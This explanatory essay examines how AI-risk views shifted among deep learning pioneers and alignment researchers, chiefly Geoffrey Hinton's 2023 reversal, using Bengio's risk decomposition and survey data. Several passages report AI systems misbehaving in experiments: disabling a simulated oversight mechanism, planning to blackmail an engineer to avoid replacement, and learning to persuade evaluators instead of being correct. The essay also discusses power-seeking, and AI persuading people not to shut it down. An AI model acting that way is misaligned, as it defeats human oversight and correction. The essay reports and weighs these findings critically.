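# Late-career reversals on AI risk by deep learning pioneers and alignment researchers

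## What counts as a reversal, and what counts as long immersion

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades building neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's AI, and in 2023 both announced that they had come to fear where it was going. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, moved in the opposite direction and came to reject arguments for AI risk that he had worked on himself. Several others who had spent years on the dangers of AI grew more optimistic about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

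When someone who knows a subject well changes their mind about it, the change may be good evidence about the subject. But "she changed her mind about AI risk" can describe several different events, and some of them give an outsider no evidence about AI.

### Deep learning and three of its builders

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. It uses a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, that pass numbers to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to reduce the network's errors over a vast number of examples. Nobody codes in the features that the network ends up using. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network,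 in which the early layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones combine them into faces. Developers of a chatbot first train a network on a huge amount of text and other material, then refine it, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They choose the data and the procedure, but much of the worry about AI starts from the fact that they cannot fully predict how the network will behave.

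Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when most computer scientists thought them a dead end. Bengio and Yann LeCun entered graduate school in the 1980s, when the idea still looked unpromising. *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 joint profile in Communications of the ACM, lists their contributions. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates the error at the network's output and sends it backward through the layers to improve the weights. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which repeat the same feature detector across an image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity across many units. Neural networks gained wide acceptance only in 2012, after Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a large margin. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known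 prize in computing, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

LeCun was a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, but he disagrees with both of them about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio think that AI could endanger human civilisation, while LeCun believes that the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. It is very unlikely that they disagree because one of them doesn't understand neural networks.

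### What people fear, and what alignment researchers do about it

The central fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues confine the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they list three conditions, all of which must hold. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them in ways that undermine control. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for example with access to computing infrastructure or permission to move money. The list helps identify where people disagree, since two people can agree about how capable AI will become and still differ about the risk because one of them doubts the propensity.

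A system could develop such a propensity without anyone wanting it to if its developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system could also learn the wrong thing from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure is sinister, but the worry is that the same kind of failure could occur in a system that can outplan the people supervising it.

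An older and more abstract argument strengthens that worry. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and survival. A system that runs a chemical plant and one that proves theorems have different goals, but neither can finish its job if someone switches it off, and both could do better with more resources. The argument does not assume malice or a human-like drive to dominate. It also does not depend on how a system was trained, so it applies widely but leaves plenty of room to doubt that it fits any particular system.

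Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and alignment researchers go at it from several directions. Some do interpretability work, which means examining the inside of a network for signs of what it is computing. Others use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, or build monitoring that should hold even if the system under watch is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem, and they report that experts split widely on how likely loss of control is: some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. (Bengio chairs that publication and Hinton is one of its senior advisers, so it is not a neutral referee of their own cases, although more than 100 experts contributed and it disclaims representing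 the chair's personal views.)

Besides loss of control, people worry that someone could deliberately tell a powerful system to do terrible things, and that it would obey. A person who says "AI could kill us" may mean either, and may change their mind about one but not the other.

### Two kinds of immersion

Long immersion can mean years spent designing and training AI systems, as with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, or years spent working on whether and how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, as with Turner and the other alignment researchers. Some people have both, since plenty of alignment research involves training networks, but someone can build AI systems for forty years and spend almost no time on the arguments about risk. Bengio comes fairly close to this. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he dated the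 start of his research career to 1986 and described reading more about AI safety only in 2023, though he had read a book on the subject some years before.

How common is that gap? Field put the question to 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning, and asked them to rate how well they knew some terms from each field. Instrumental convergence was new to 63% of them, or known only as a name. For "the AI alignment problem" the figure was 33%, and for "machine learning algorithms" it was zero. The comparison flatters machine learning a little, because everyone in the trade has met its most basic term. Two specialised ones, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, drew blanks from 43% and 41%. Still, a concept that sits near the centre of the case for AI risk was less familiar to these experts than fairly obscure pieces of statistics. The ignorance ran the other way too, if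 less strongly: the safety researchers in the sample knew the harder machine learning concepts less well than their colleagues did. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

The data give only weak support to the view, which Field leans toward, that builders are unworried because they haven't read the literature. Respondents who were familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to disagree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also go the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the risks. And 51% of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, so a fair number must have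 held something like the idea without knowing its name. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases one warning about technological danger, and their opinions barely changed, though five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of it. The sample is also small. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and at most ten of them were safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The survey does establish fairly well the more modest point that expertise in making AI is separate from knowledge of the arguments about its dangers, and that many people have a lot of one and little of the other.

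Either kind of immersion usually brings colleagues, income and a reputation. In 2019 Hinton was an engineering fellow at Google, LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, and Bengio advised Microsoft. A builder who decides that the technology may be catastrophic has to reconsider the purpose of his career. Alignment research has its own fellowships, employers and circles of friends, and a researcher who decides that the danger is small loses the reason for her job. Both groups are therefore under pressure to keep their views. This pressure could produce entrenchment, which means holding a view more firmly than the evidence warrants because of the years, reputation or identity invested in it. Whether it does has to be settled by evidence, since a person can have a lot invested in a view and still hold it for good reasons.

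### Five things that can change

Here, a reversal is a large, publicly stated change in how dangerous a person thinks advanced AI is, in either direction. But outsiders often see only the public statement.

A hypothetical researcher, Marta, has built speech-recognition networks for thirty years. In 2018 she tells a newspaper that superhuman AI does not worry her, and in 2024 she tells the same newspaper that it frightens her. At least five different histories would fit those two interviews.

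- Her arrival estimate rose. This is her probability that AI surpassing humans will exist by a given date. In 2018 she thought such systems were a century off, and the language models of the next few years persuaded her that they might be fifteen years off. She always assumed that they would be hazardous once they existed, and she still thinks them exactly as hazardous as before.
- Her conditional risk rose. This is her probability of catastrophe given that such AI exists. She had expected it by 2040 all along, but took it for granted that engineers could switch it off. Then she read about laboratory tests in which a model with orders to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and she stopped taking it for granted.
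- She began to attend to a risk that she had already granted. Had anyone asked in 2018, she would have put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and she would say 5% today. In between she spent a week preparing for a public debate, and for the first time pictured what the 5% consisted of.
- She became free, or willing, to speak. She was frightened in 2018 too, but her employer sold the product and she liked her employer. In 2023 she retired.
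- Her work changed. Her laboratory closed, she found a post in interpretability, and the newspaper now introduces her as a safety researcher. She has picked up the vocabulary of her new colleagues, and "it frightens me" is how people there talk. Her probabilities are where they always were.

Each of these can also happen in the opposite direction. An alignment researcher might lower his estimate of conditional risk because he expected AI systems to follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, and then found that they mostly understand what people mean. Or he might have doubted the danger for years but admitted his doubts only after leaving an institute whose donors believed the danger was real.

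Only changes in the arrival estimate or the conditional risk strictly meet the definition, because only those are changes in what someone believes about the danger. The other three matter because they can sound the same in an interview and because people seldom change in one respect at a time. Time describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed a winter and much of a spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally, to a new idea of how soon AI could surpass people. His arrival estimate and his feelings therefore changed in the same few months. Hinton left Google in the month he went public, which raises the question of what he was free to say before. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that his stated reasons were his age and a change of mind about digital intelligence.

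Telling a reversal from long immersion requires finding out how the person would have answered the same precise question earlier, preferably from something they wrote at the time. Memory is a poor substitute because someone who has recently changed their mind has reason to remember their old self as more ignorant than it was.

### The arithmetic of arrival and catastrophe

The difference between the arrival estimate and the conditional risk is worth putting in numbers, because it decides what a reversal is about. In the simplest form:

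risk by a date = arrival estimate × conditional risk

Suppose Marta's conditional risk stays at 15%. In 2018 she gives a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans will exist by 2045, so her risk by that date is 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. In 2024 she gives a 90% chance, which raises her risk ninefold to 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%. She will sound like a convert, and in a sense she is one, but she has not changed any of her opinions about alignment, instrumental convergence or whether people could keep control. The table compares her with Tom, an invented alignment researcher who changes in a different way. All the figures are made up.

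| Invented case | Arrival estimate (by 2045) | Conditional risk | Risk by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta in 2018 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Marta in 2024 | 90% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Tom in 2018 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Tom in 2024 | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Tom has cut his conditional risk to a fifth of what it was, a huge change in how dangerous he thinks such systems would be. But he also expects them much sooner, so his overall risk estimate has hardly moved. A journalist who asked only for the final figure would report that Marta had reversed and Tom hadn't. Marta and Tom could both have updated correctly, because she was responding to news about how fast AI is coming and he was responding mostly to news about what it is like.

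The date matters a great deal. If Marta always believed that machines would eventually surpass people, and the newspaper had asked her for the risk over all future time, she would have put the chance of their doing so near 100% and the risk at 15% in both interviews. On that reading, she came to expect the danger sooner, which is still a good reason to worry or to change jobs, but she did not come to think that AI was more dangerous.

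The formula also doesn't show that its two parts are connected. If AI arrives sooner, alignment researchers have less time to prepare, so a person who raises the arrival estimate might reasonably raise the conditional risk as well. If Marta raises her conditional risk from 15% to 20% for this reason, her 2024 figure becomes 18%. An outsider should then ask whether she raised it because she learned something about alignment or only because she now expects AI sooner.

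Bengio has published a more detailed version of the same calculation. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
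- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The bracket in the middle is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. With invented values of 50%, 20%, 10% and 60% for A to D, the bracket is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Multiplying that by the 40% chance that the defences fail gives a conditional risk of 11.2%, and multiplying again by A gives a total of 5.6%. Raising A alone to 90% makes the total about 10%. Splitting up the conditional risk this way shows which estimate changed when someone changed their mind. Someone who has come to trust people less will raise B, someone who has come to doubt alignment will raise C, and someone with new faith in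 cyberdefence will raise D, which lowers the total.

Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have shifted before. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Hinton and Bengio were therefore revising their expectations when much of the field was doing the same. However, the wording of the question matters even more than the year. Asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, respondents to the same survey gave a 50% date of 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap of about 69 years as a framing effect. A person who answered one version in 2018 and the other in 2024 could appear to have reversed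 without changing their mind.

Headline figures for catastrophe are harder to interpret, because most of them combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the risk it would pose if it did. One question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It named no date and didn't ask respondents to assume that advanced AI exists. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version to their audience, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of that difference to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI. Individual estimates are also hard to compare.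 Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites one researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no date attached, and another, Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the two estimates differ in timeframe and conditions, they don't show which man is more worried about alignment.

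### Two separate questions

The cases of Hinton and Bengio, and of Turner and the other optimists, bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how far a reversal should change the view of an outsider who cannot check the arguments personally. The second is whether long immersion in a subject fixes a person's views or can overturn them.

The same case can be strong evidence about AI risk and useless as evidence about long immersion, or the reverse. If Marta was frightened all along and spoke up only when she retired, we learn something about employers from her story and almost nothing about AI. If a student six months into the field finds a flaw in a famous argument for catastrophe and announces that he no longer believes it, outsiders should care about the flaw, but he hasn't been in the field long enough for his case to be evidence about immersion. Reversals in opposite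 directions are conflicting evidence about risk, at least where they concern the same quantity. They can still support the same conclusion about immersion, since a builder who became afraid and an alignment researcher who became hopeful both changed their minds about a subject after years in it.

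## Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind in 2023

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. Near the end of the meeting, he talked with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports the conversation, which is the best evidence of what Hinton thought about AI risk before he became well known for his concern about it.

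Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said biological hardwiring can let a baby control its mother, but less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

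It isn't clear what he was hopeless about. Earlier that day Bostrom had complained to the audience that people thought the problem of control was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself. Hinton may well have been borrowing the phrase, in which case his remark was about control. But when Bostrom asked him to explain, he talked about governments, and it was a reporter who brought up machines with plans of their own. In Bengio's four-part calculation, Hinton volunteered a high value for B, the chance that someone deliberately orders a catastrophe, but gave his view of C, the chance of dangerous misalignment, only when pressed.

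His other statements from before 2023 are mostly about whether neural networks work. Wright (2026), who interviewed him in 1983, remembers an ebullient advocate for a maverick research programme, and doubts that even Hinton then saw how powerful it could be. In a 2018 lecture Hinton was still making the case for it, observing that language systems work much better when nobody builds any linguistic knowledge into them. Hinton said on WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that the usual objection had been that a network could never start from random connection strengths and learn anything complicated.

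Hinton did not expect AI until 2070 because he doubted that neural networks running on ordinary computers could match the human brain. He still had more faith in neural networks than almost anyone, and he was too optimistic about some uses. In 2016 he predicted that AI would take over the reading of medical scans within five years, but he has since conceded, in a BBC interview that Stellar Moments summarises, that it needs two or three times as long.

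### Why he stopped thinking the brain had the better method

Hinton had always wanted to understand the brain. He said in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that he used to dream of winning a Nobel Prize for working out how it functions. He won one in 2024 without having worked that out. He long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to Brown's report on a talk he gave in May 2023. If so, the way to improve the models is to make them more like brains, which he tried to do with hardware during his last years at Google.

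The appeal of analogue hardware was that it could use much less electricity. A digital computer spends a lot of energy forcing every component to be exactly a 0 or a 1, so that the same program does exactly the same thing on any machine that can run it. A brain's cells are imprecise analogue devices, no two alike, and it runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. Engineers could build chips that work in a similar way, using voltages to represent numbers and the physics of the circuit to multiply them with very little energy. Each chip would differ slightly from the next, but a network that learned on a particular chip could adapt to its quirks and even exploit them.

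This makes training difficult. Backpropagation, the method Hinton had helped to develop, requires precise knowledge of what each layer of the network computed, and nobody has that for an analogue chip whose components vary. In December 2022 he published an alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which runs data forward through the network twice and never sends an error signal back. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, calls procedures of this type promising for analogue hardware. It also explains the drawback, which Hinton called "mortal computation". Once software and hardware are no longer separate, the knowledge in the connection strengths is lost when the hardware fails.

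Hinton changed his mind by thinking through the drawbacks of mortal computation. If a mortal machine has learned quantum mechanics and its chip is wearing out, copying its weights to a new chip is useless, because those weights work only with the old chip's peculiarities. Instead, the old machine has to teach a new one by producing answers, and the new machine adjusts its own, quite different weights until its answers are similar. People also have to pass on knowledge by teaching. Hinton told his audience in 2023 that getting somebody else to know what he knows about quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process".

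Identical digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn without teaching each other. For example, two copies might both start with a particular weight at 0.50. Copy A trains on medical papers and calculates that raising the weight by 0.04 would reduce its errors. Copy B trains on legal contracts and calculates that the weight should go down by 0.01. They exchange these numbers, average them, and both move the weight to 0.515. Once they have done this for every weight, each copy has learned from both sets of documents, although it has seen only one. This works only because each weight does the same job in both copies, which is not true of the connections in any two brains.

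Round numbers can illustrate the gap. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. A fast data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits a second could send them all to another machine in 160 seconds. A person who conveys 50 bits a second by talking would need about 10,000 years. A student of quantum mechanics doesn't need a replica of the teacher's brain, but even if only one bit in a million were worth passing on, the teacher would have to talk for almost four days without a break.

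In the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 2024, which Gardels summarised for Noema, Hinton described thousands of identical digital agents that study thousands of different datasets and share the results. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Unlike an analogue chip, these agents are also immortal, because anyone who has stored their weights can run them again on new hardware.

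By 2023, it was common knowledge that software outlives hardware, and engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years. Hinton had long known both facts. He had thought of digital computers' high power consumption as a defect, but he came to see it as the tradeoff for an advantage that brains cannot have. His case is unusual because he changed his mind mainly by reassessing information he already had. An outsider who follows the argument can therefore judge it without taking his word for anything.

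Hinton's argument shows that digital systems can pool far more experience than people can, but not that they make better use of each piece. A child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture book, while a chatbot has had to read more text than a person could get through in many lifetimes. In the talk that Brown reports, Hinton answered that the models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet know a thousand times as much, so their learning procedure must pack knowledge in very efficiently. That is suggestive, but a system that has read so much more ought to know more, and we can infer little from its breadth about how it would compare with a brain that had the same material. Hinton himself distinguished knowledge from reasoning at the time. He told the BBC, in remarks carried by Fortune (2023), that GPT-4 was far ahead of any person in general knowledge but not as good at reasoning.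 He thought the systems were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be". His argument explained how digital systems could surpass people, but he had to judge how soon they would from the rate of progress.

### A model that could explain jokes

Hinton was also persuaded in part by a simpler observation, that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator, and he concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence, which would replace us if it was. To explain a joke, a system has to identify what the listener expects and how the last line defeats that expectation. Nobody had programmed PaLM to do this. It had learned to predict text, and Hinton took its explanations as a sign of understanding. A sceptic can reply that the internet contains many jokes with explanations attached. Explaining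 jokes is weak evidence on its own, but Hinton had watched these systems improve for decades and had his own idea of what they should find hard.

Hinton's change of mind is hard to date to a single moment, although people tend to describe such changes that way and interviewers encourage them to. PaLM appeared in the spring of 2022, while Gardels places the "epiphany" at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Between the two, in December 2022, Hinton published the Forward-Forward paper and was still developing a method for brain-like hardware, so PaLM did not make him drop that work at once. Probably the shock came first and the argument about copies came later, as his explanation of why the shock was justified.

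### From subgoals to control

Hinton's argument that a system that knows more than people do could be dangerous starts from the way people accomplish complicated tasks, which is by breaking them into smaller goals. A useful AI system will have to do the same, so he expects that someone will eventually give it the ability to create its own subgoals. In May 2023 he noted that some versions of ChatGPT already had this ability. He used Vladimir Putin to illustrate the incentive in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence* reports on. Hinton said Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians, and that if he wanted them to be good at it, he would let them work out how instead of micromanaging them.

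One subgoal helps with almost everything, and Hinton described it to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, as "get more control." More energy for its chips or more copies of itself would help a system with nearly any task. Hinton expects a capable system to notice this very quickly, and in the talk that Brown reports he said that "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble." This idea is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom, whom Hinton had talked to, had presented a version of it in a well-known book, which Khatchadourian described in 2015, eight years before Hinton began using the idea to warn the public.

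Hinton thinks a program without hands could take control by persuading people. In his view, a system that has read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and is much smarter than its users, would manipulate them without their noticing. For the same reason, he said in a BBC Newsnight interview in January 2026 that turning such a system off won't work. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*, which reports the interview, takes him to mean that the system could persuade people to leave it on.

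The weakest step in the argument is the one from "control would help" to "so the system will go after it". Most employees can see that they would get more done with their manager's powers, but few try to seize them. Whether a trained AI system would try depends on its training, which the general argument doesn't cover. Hinton has tried to fill this gap in two ways. In the Romanes Lecture he argued from evolution that if several superintelligent systems compete, the ones that grab the most resources will win, so the survivors will tend to seek resources even if nobody designed them that way. This seems right for systems that compete without supervision, but while companies decide which systems to keep, selection could just as well favour obedience. He has also pointed to experiments. SlashGear's *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'* reports a talk to American state legislators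 in which he described one of them. Researchers fed an AI system the emails of a fictional company, from which it could learn that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it. It drew up a plan to blackmail him, though nobody had suggested blackmail. The researchers had arranged the scene so that blackmail was the obvious move, so the result is little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a system can go from seeing that control would help to trying to get it.

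Hinton still appeals to precedent. In a 2026 documentary reviewed by TheWrap, he asks how many examples anyone knows of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. There are some when the gap is small, as when presidents give orders to physicists, but none when it is large. However, the known examples all involve animals, which evolved their own appetites long before anybody tried to control them. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a system that people build from scratch is comparable.

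### The numbers he gives

Hinton does not like to put a probability on catastrophe, and his figures are hard to compare. In the 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that if you ask how likely something bad is, such as a serious illness in the family, an optimist will say 5% and a pessimist will say it is certain. A mildly depressed person will say perhaps 40% and will usually be right. Hinton added that he was now mildly depressed. When Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would kill billions of people, he said he didn't want to give a number, then offered 50%. He credited Pascal, in what he called a very sloppy summary, with the principle that this is the figure to give for two alternatives when you understand very little about them. His 50% was therefore a way of declaring ignorance, and the same principle would have given him 33% if he had divided the future into three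 outcomes.

Since 2025, the figure usually attributed to Hinton has been 10 to 20%. TechSpot quotes it from an April 2025 CBS interview as the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans, and Fortune (2026) was still citing it in March 2026. *Guyon Espiner on interviewing the Godfather of AI* gives "up to 20%", from Espiner's own 2025 interview, as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. That is a different event, since AI could take control without killing everyone.

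These figures don't show that Hinton's estimate fell from 50% to 15%, because they describe different events, none has a time limit, and he never claimed much precision for any of them. In October 2026 he told The Guardian, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, since nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Either 10% or 20% serves that purpose. If he is nearly sure that AI will surpass people at some point, as his remarks since 2023 suggest, then his figure for all future time is close to his estimate of the risk given that AI does surpass people, which would also be somewhere around 10 to 20%.

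### Leaving Google

Hinton had worked for Google since 2013. His resignation became public at the start of May 2023, when he was 75. He gave several reasons for leaving, including his age, though the popular version is that he quit to sound the alarm. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to talk about AI safety without having to worry about how it would affect Google's business. But Hern (2023), in *‘We’ve discovered the secret of immortality’*, reports that Hinton began and ended their interview by saying he had left on good terms. He thought that Google had done nothing wrong, and that in a capitalist system nobody could expect it not to compete with Microsoft.

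Later accounts simplify Hinton's resignation by leaving out his age. Espiner writes that he left "so he could warn of" AI's dangers, and Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* says that he left to speak freely. His age matters to anyone who treats the resignation as evidence of his sincerity. When a scientist gives up a job he would otherwise have kept for fifteen years in order to say what he thinks, that is a reason to believe he means it. Hinton was 75, so he gave up less. Nobody seems to doubt his sincerity, but the resignation is weaker evidence of it than the headlines suggest.

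In the week he left Google, Hinton told Reuters that a six-month pause, which more than 1,100 prominent figures in technology had called for, was "utterly unrealistic". Fortune (2023) quotes that remark and a tweet in which he wrote that the possible benefits were so great that development should continue, with comparable resources for safety. He also put himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". Eight years earlier he had placed himself in a different camp. This time he thought there was work to be done, though he wasn't sure there was a solution.

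### Mothers, babies and the word "doomer"

*AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, an opinion piece published in Time in December 2025, describes Hinton's suggestion that the model for AI should be a mother and her baby rather than an intelligent assistant, because people may survive if AI systems care more about people than about themselves. "We are the babies," Hinton told Zhao (2025) in an interview the same month. He expected the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because they assume that humans must stay in charge.

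Hinton had already used the example of a baby and its mother at the Royal Society in 2015. He mentioned it then, before reaching a gloomy conclusion, as the one exception in which something less intelligent gets its way with something more intelligent. Ten years later he made it his plan. His explanation in 2015 was that biology hardwires the mother, which points to an obvious problem with the plan, since nobody knows how to hardwire anything of the kind into a neural network. Hinton doesn't claim otherwise. SlashGear reports that he told the Canadian Senate that nobody currently knows a solution that will work.

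Hinton has an answer to the objection that a superintelligent system able to rewrite its own code could simply delete its maternal instinct. He told Zhao that most human mothers would not switch off theirs if they could, even though life might be easier without it. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a system judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now, and one that cares about people will see that they would come to harm if it stopped caring. But the same mechanism makes a badly trained system dangerous, because it would hold on to its goals just as firmly. The proposal would make good training permanent once somebody had achieved it, but achieving it is the alignment problem, which was already unsolved. The proposal also gives up people's ability to correct the system, just as a baby cannot correct a mother who is wrong about what is good for it.

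Hinton became more politically active in 2026. He briefed US senators in September and joined the call to slow AI development, as WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reports. In October he was one of 400 scientists who asked for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He now wants a regulator similar to the American one for drugs, which would require companies to prove that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* also quotes him as saying on CNN that it would be foolish to keep developing these systems until we understand how to live with them. In his May 2023 tweet, by contrast, he called a pause unrealistic. The change does not necessarily mean that he thinks AI is more dangerous than he did then. In 2023 he was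 predicting what governments and companies would do, and by autumn 2026 politicians were at least discussing a slowdown.

*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026), the Guardian's interview of 3 November 2026, has the bleakest headline, that we might turn out to have been better off without AI, but in it Hinton says he is no "doomer". 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) takes this to mean that he does not think AI will necessarily exterminate humanity and still believes it could bring a bright future. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports him saying that catastrophe is not preordained, and that within a decade, perhaps sooner, we will know whether people can manage the dangers. According to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*, his gut feeling is that we are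 still in control. These remarks are consistent with his estimate that a takeover has a 10 to 20% chance of happening, and so is unlikely, though some readers took them as a softening of his position.

He also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will cause a "Chernobyl", by which he meant an attack that knocks out power supplies or paralyses the payment system for a week, and from which the world would recover. He compared the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents to the smaller accident at Three Mile Island. The reports differ on whether the blackout would be worldwide or merely severe, so people could disagree about whether an event fits the prediction. But it is easier to check than his warnings about takeover, which have no deadline.

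### Which of his beliefs moved

Hinton's estimate of when AI would arrive clearly changed. In 2015 he put it at least 55 years off. In May 2023 he thought that AI might soon be more intelligent than people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he thought general AI could be ten years away or less and that progress had outrun even his revised expectations. His opinion of what happens after that looks far steadier. He made the remark about the track record of less intelligent things in 2015 and repeated it in the Romanes Lecture and the 2026 documentary. If anything, his language about control has become milder, since "hopeless" is a strong word for a risk of 10 to 20%. On this reading, Hinton resembles the invented Marta, who always thought that such machines would be hazardous and then learned that they were coming in her lifetime.

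There are good reasons not to accept that reading in full. Hinton says he changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours, rather than about dates, and that comparison affects the conditional risk too. Before 2023 he thought the brain was the better device, so the AI he expected some time after 2070 would presumably have caught up with people and perhaps gone a little past them. He now expects AI that pools the experience of thousands of copies and cannot die. If the chance of keeping control shrinks as the gap in intelligence grows, his conditional risk should have gone up along with his arrival estimate, and for the same reason. He could therefore use the same sentence about less intelligent things in 2015 and 2026 but mean a greater danger in 2026.

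The evidence from 2015 is also slight. Hinton spoke only a few sentences at the end of a conference, gave no probability, and the pessimism he volunteered was about governments. He did not mention subgoals or a drive for control, perhaps because he had not thought about them or perhaps because he was keeping his remarks short. His forecast of when advanced AI would arrive later moved by decades, which is well documented. His estimate of the risk once it arrives probably rose too, but nobody can now recover by how much, probably including Hinton.

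Hinton's attention to the risk certainly changed too. In 2015 he granted that the outlook was grim but continued his research because it was too interesting to stop. In 2023 he said that the risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", so he seems to have begun acting on his opinion because the danger now looked near. Greater freedom to speak explains only part of the change, since he already worked at Google when he told a New Yorker reporter that people would struggle to control a more intelligent machine. A scientist's gloom about 2070 does an employer little harm, but it would have been awkward to say the same about the chatbots that Google was racing to release, and leaving made it easy. His departure therefore helps explain why the warnings came in May 2023 and were so loud, but not his argument about digital copies, which he would have had no reason to invent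 for the occasion.

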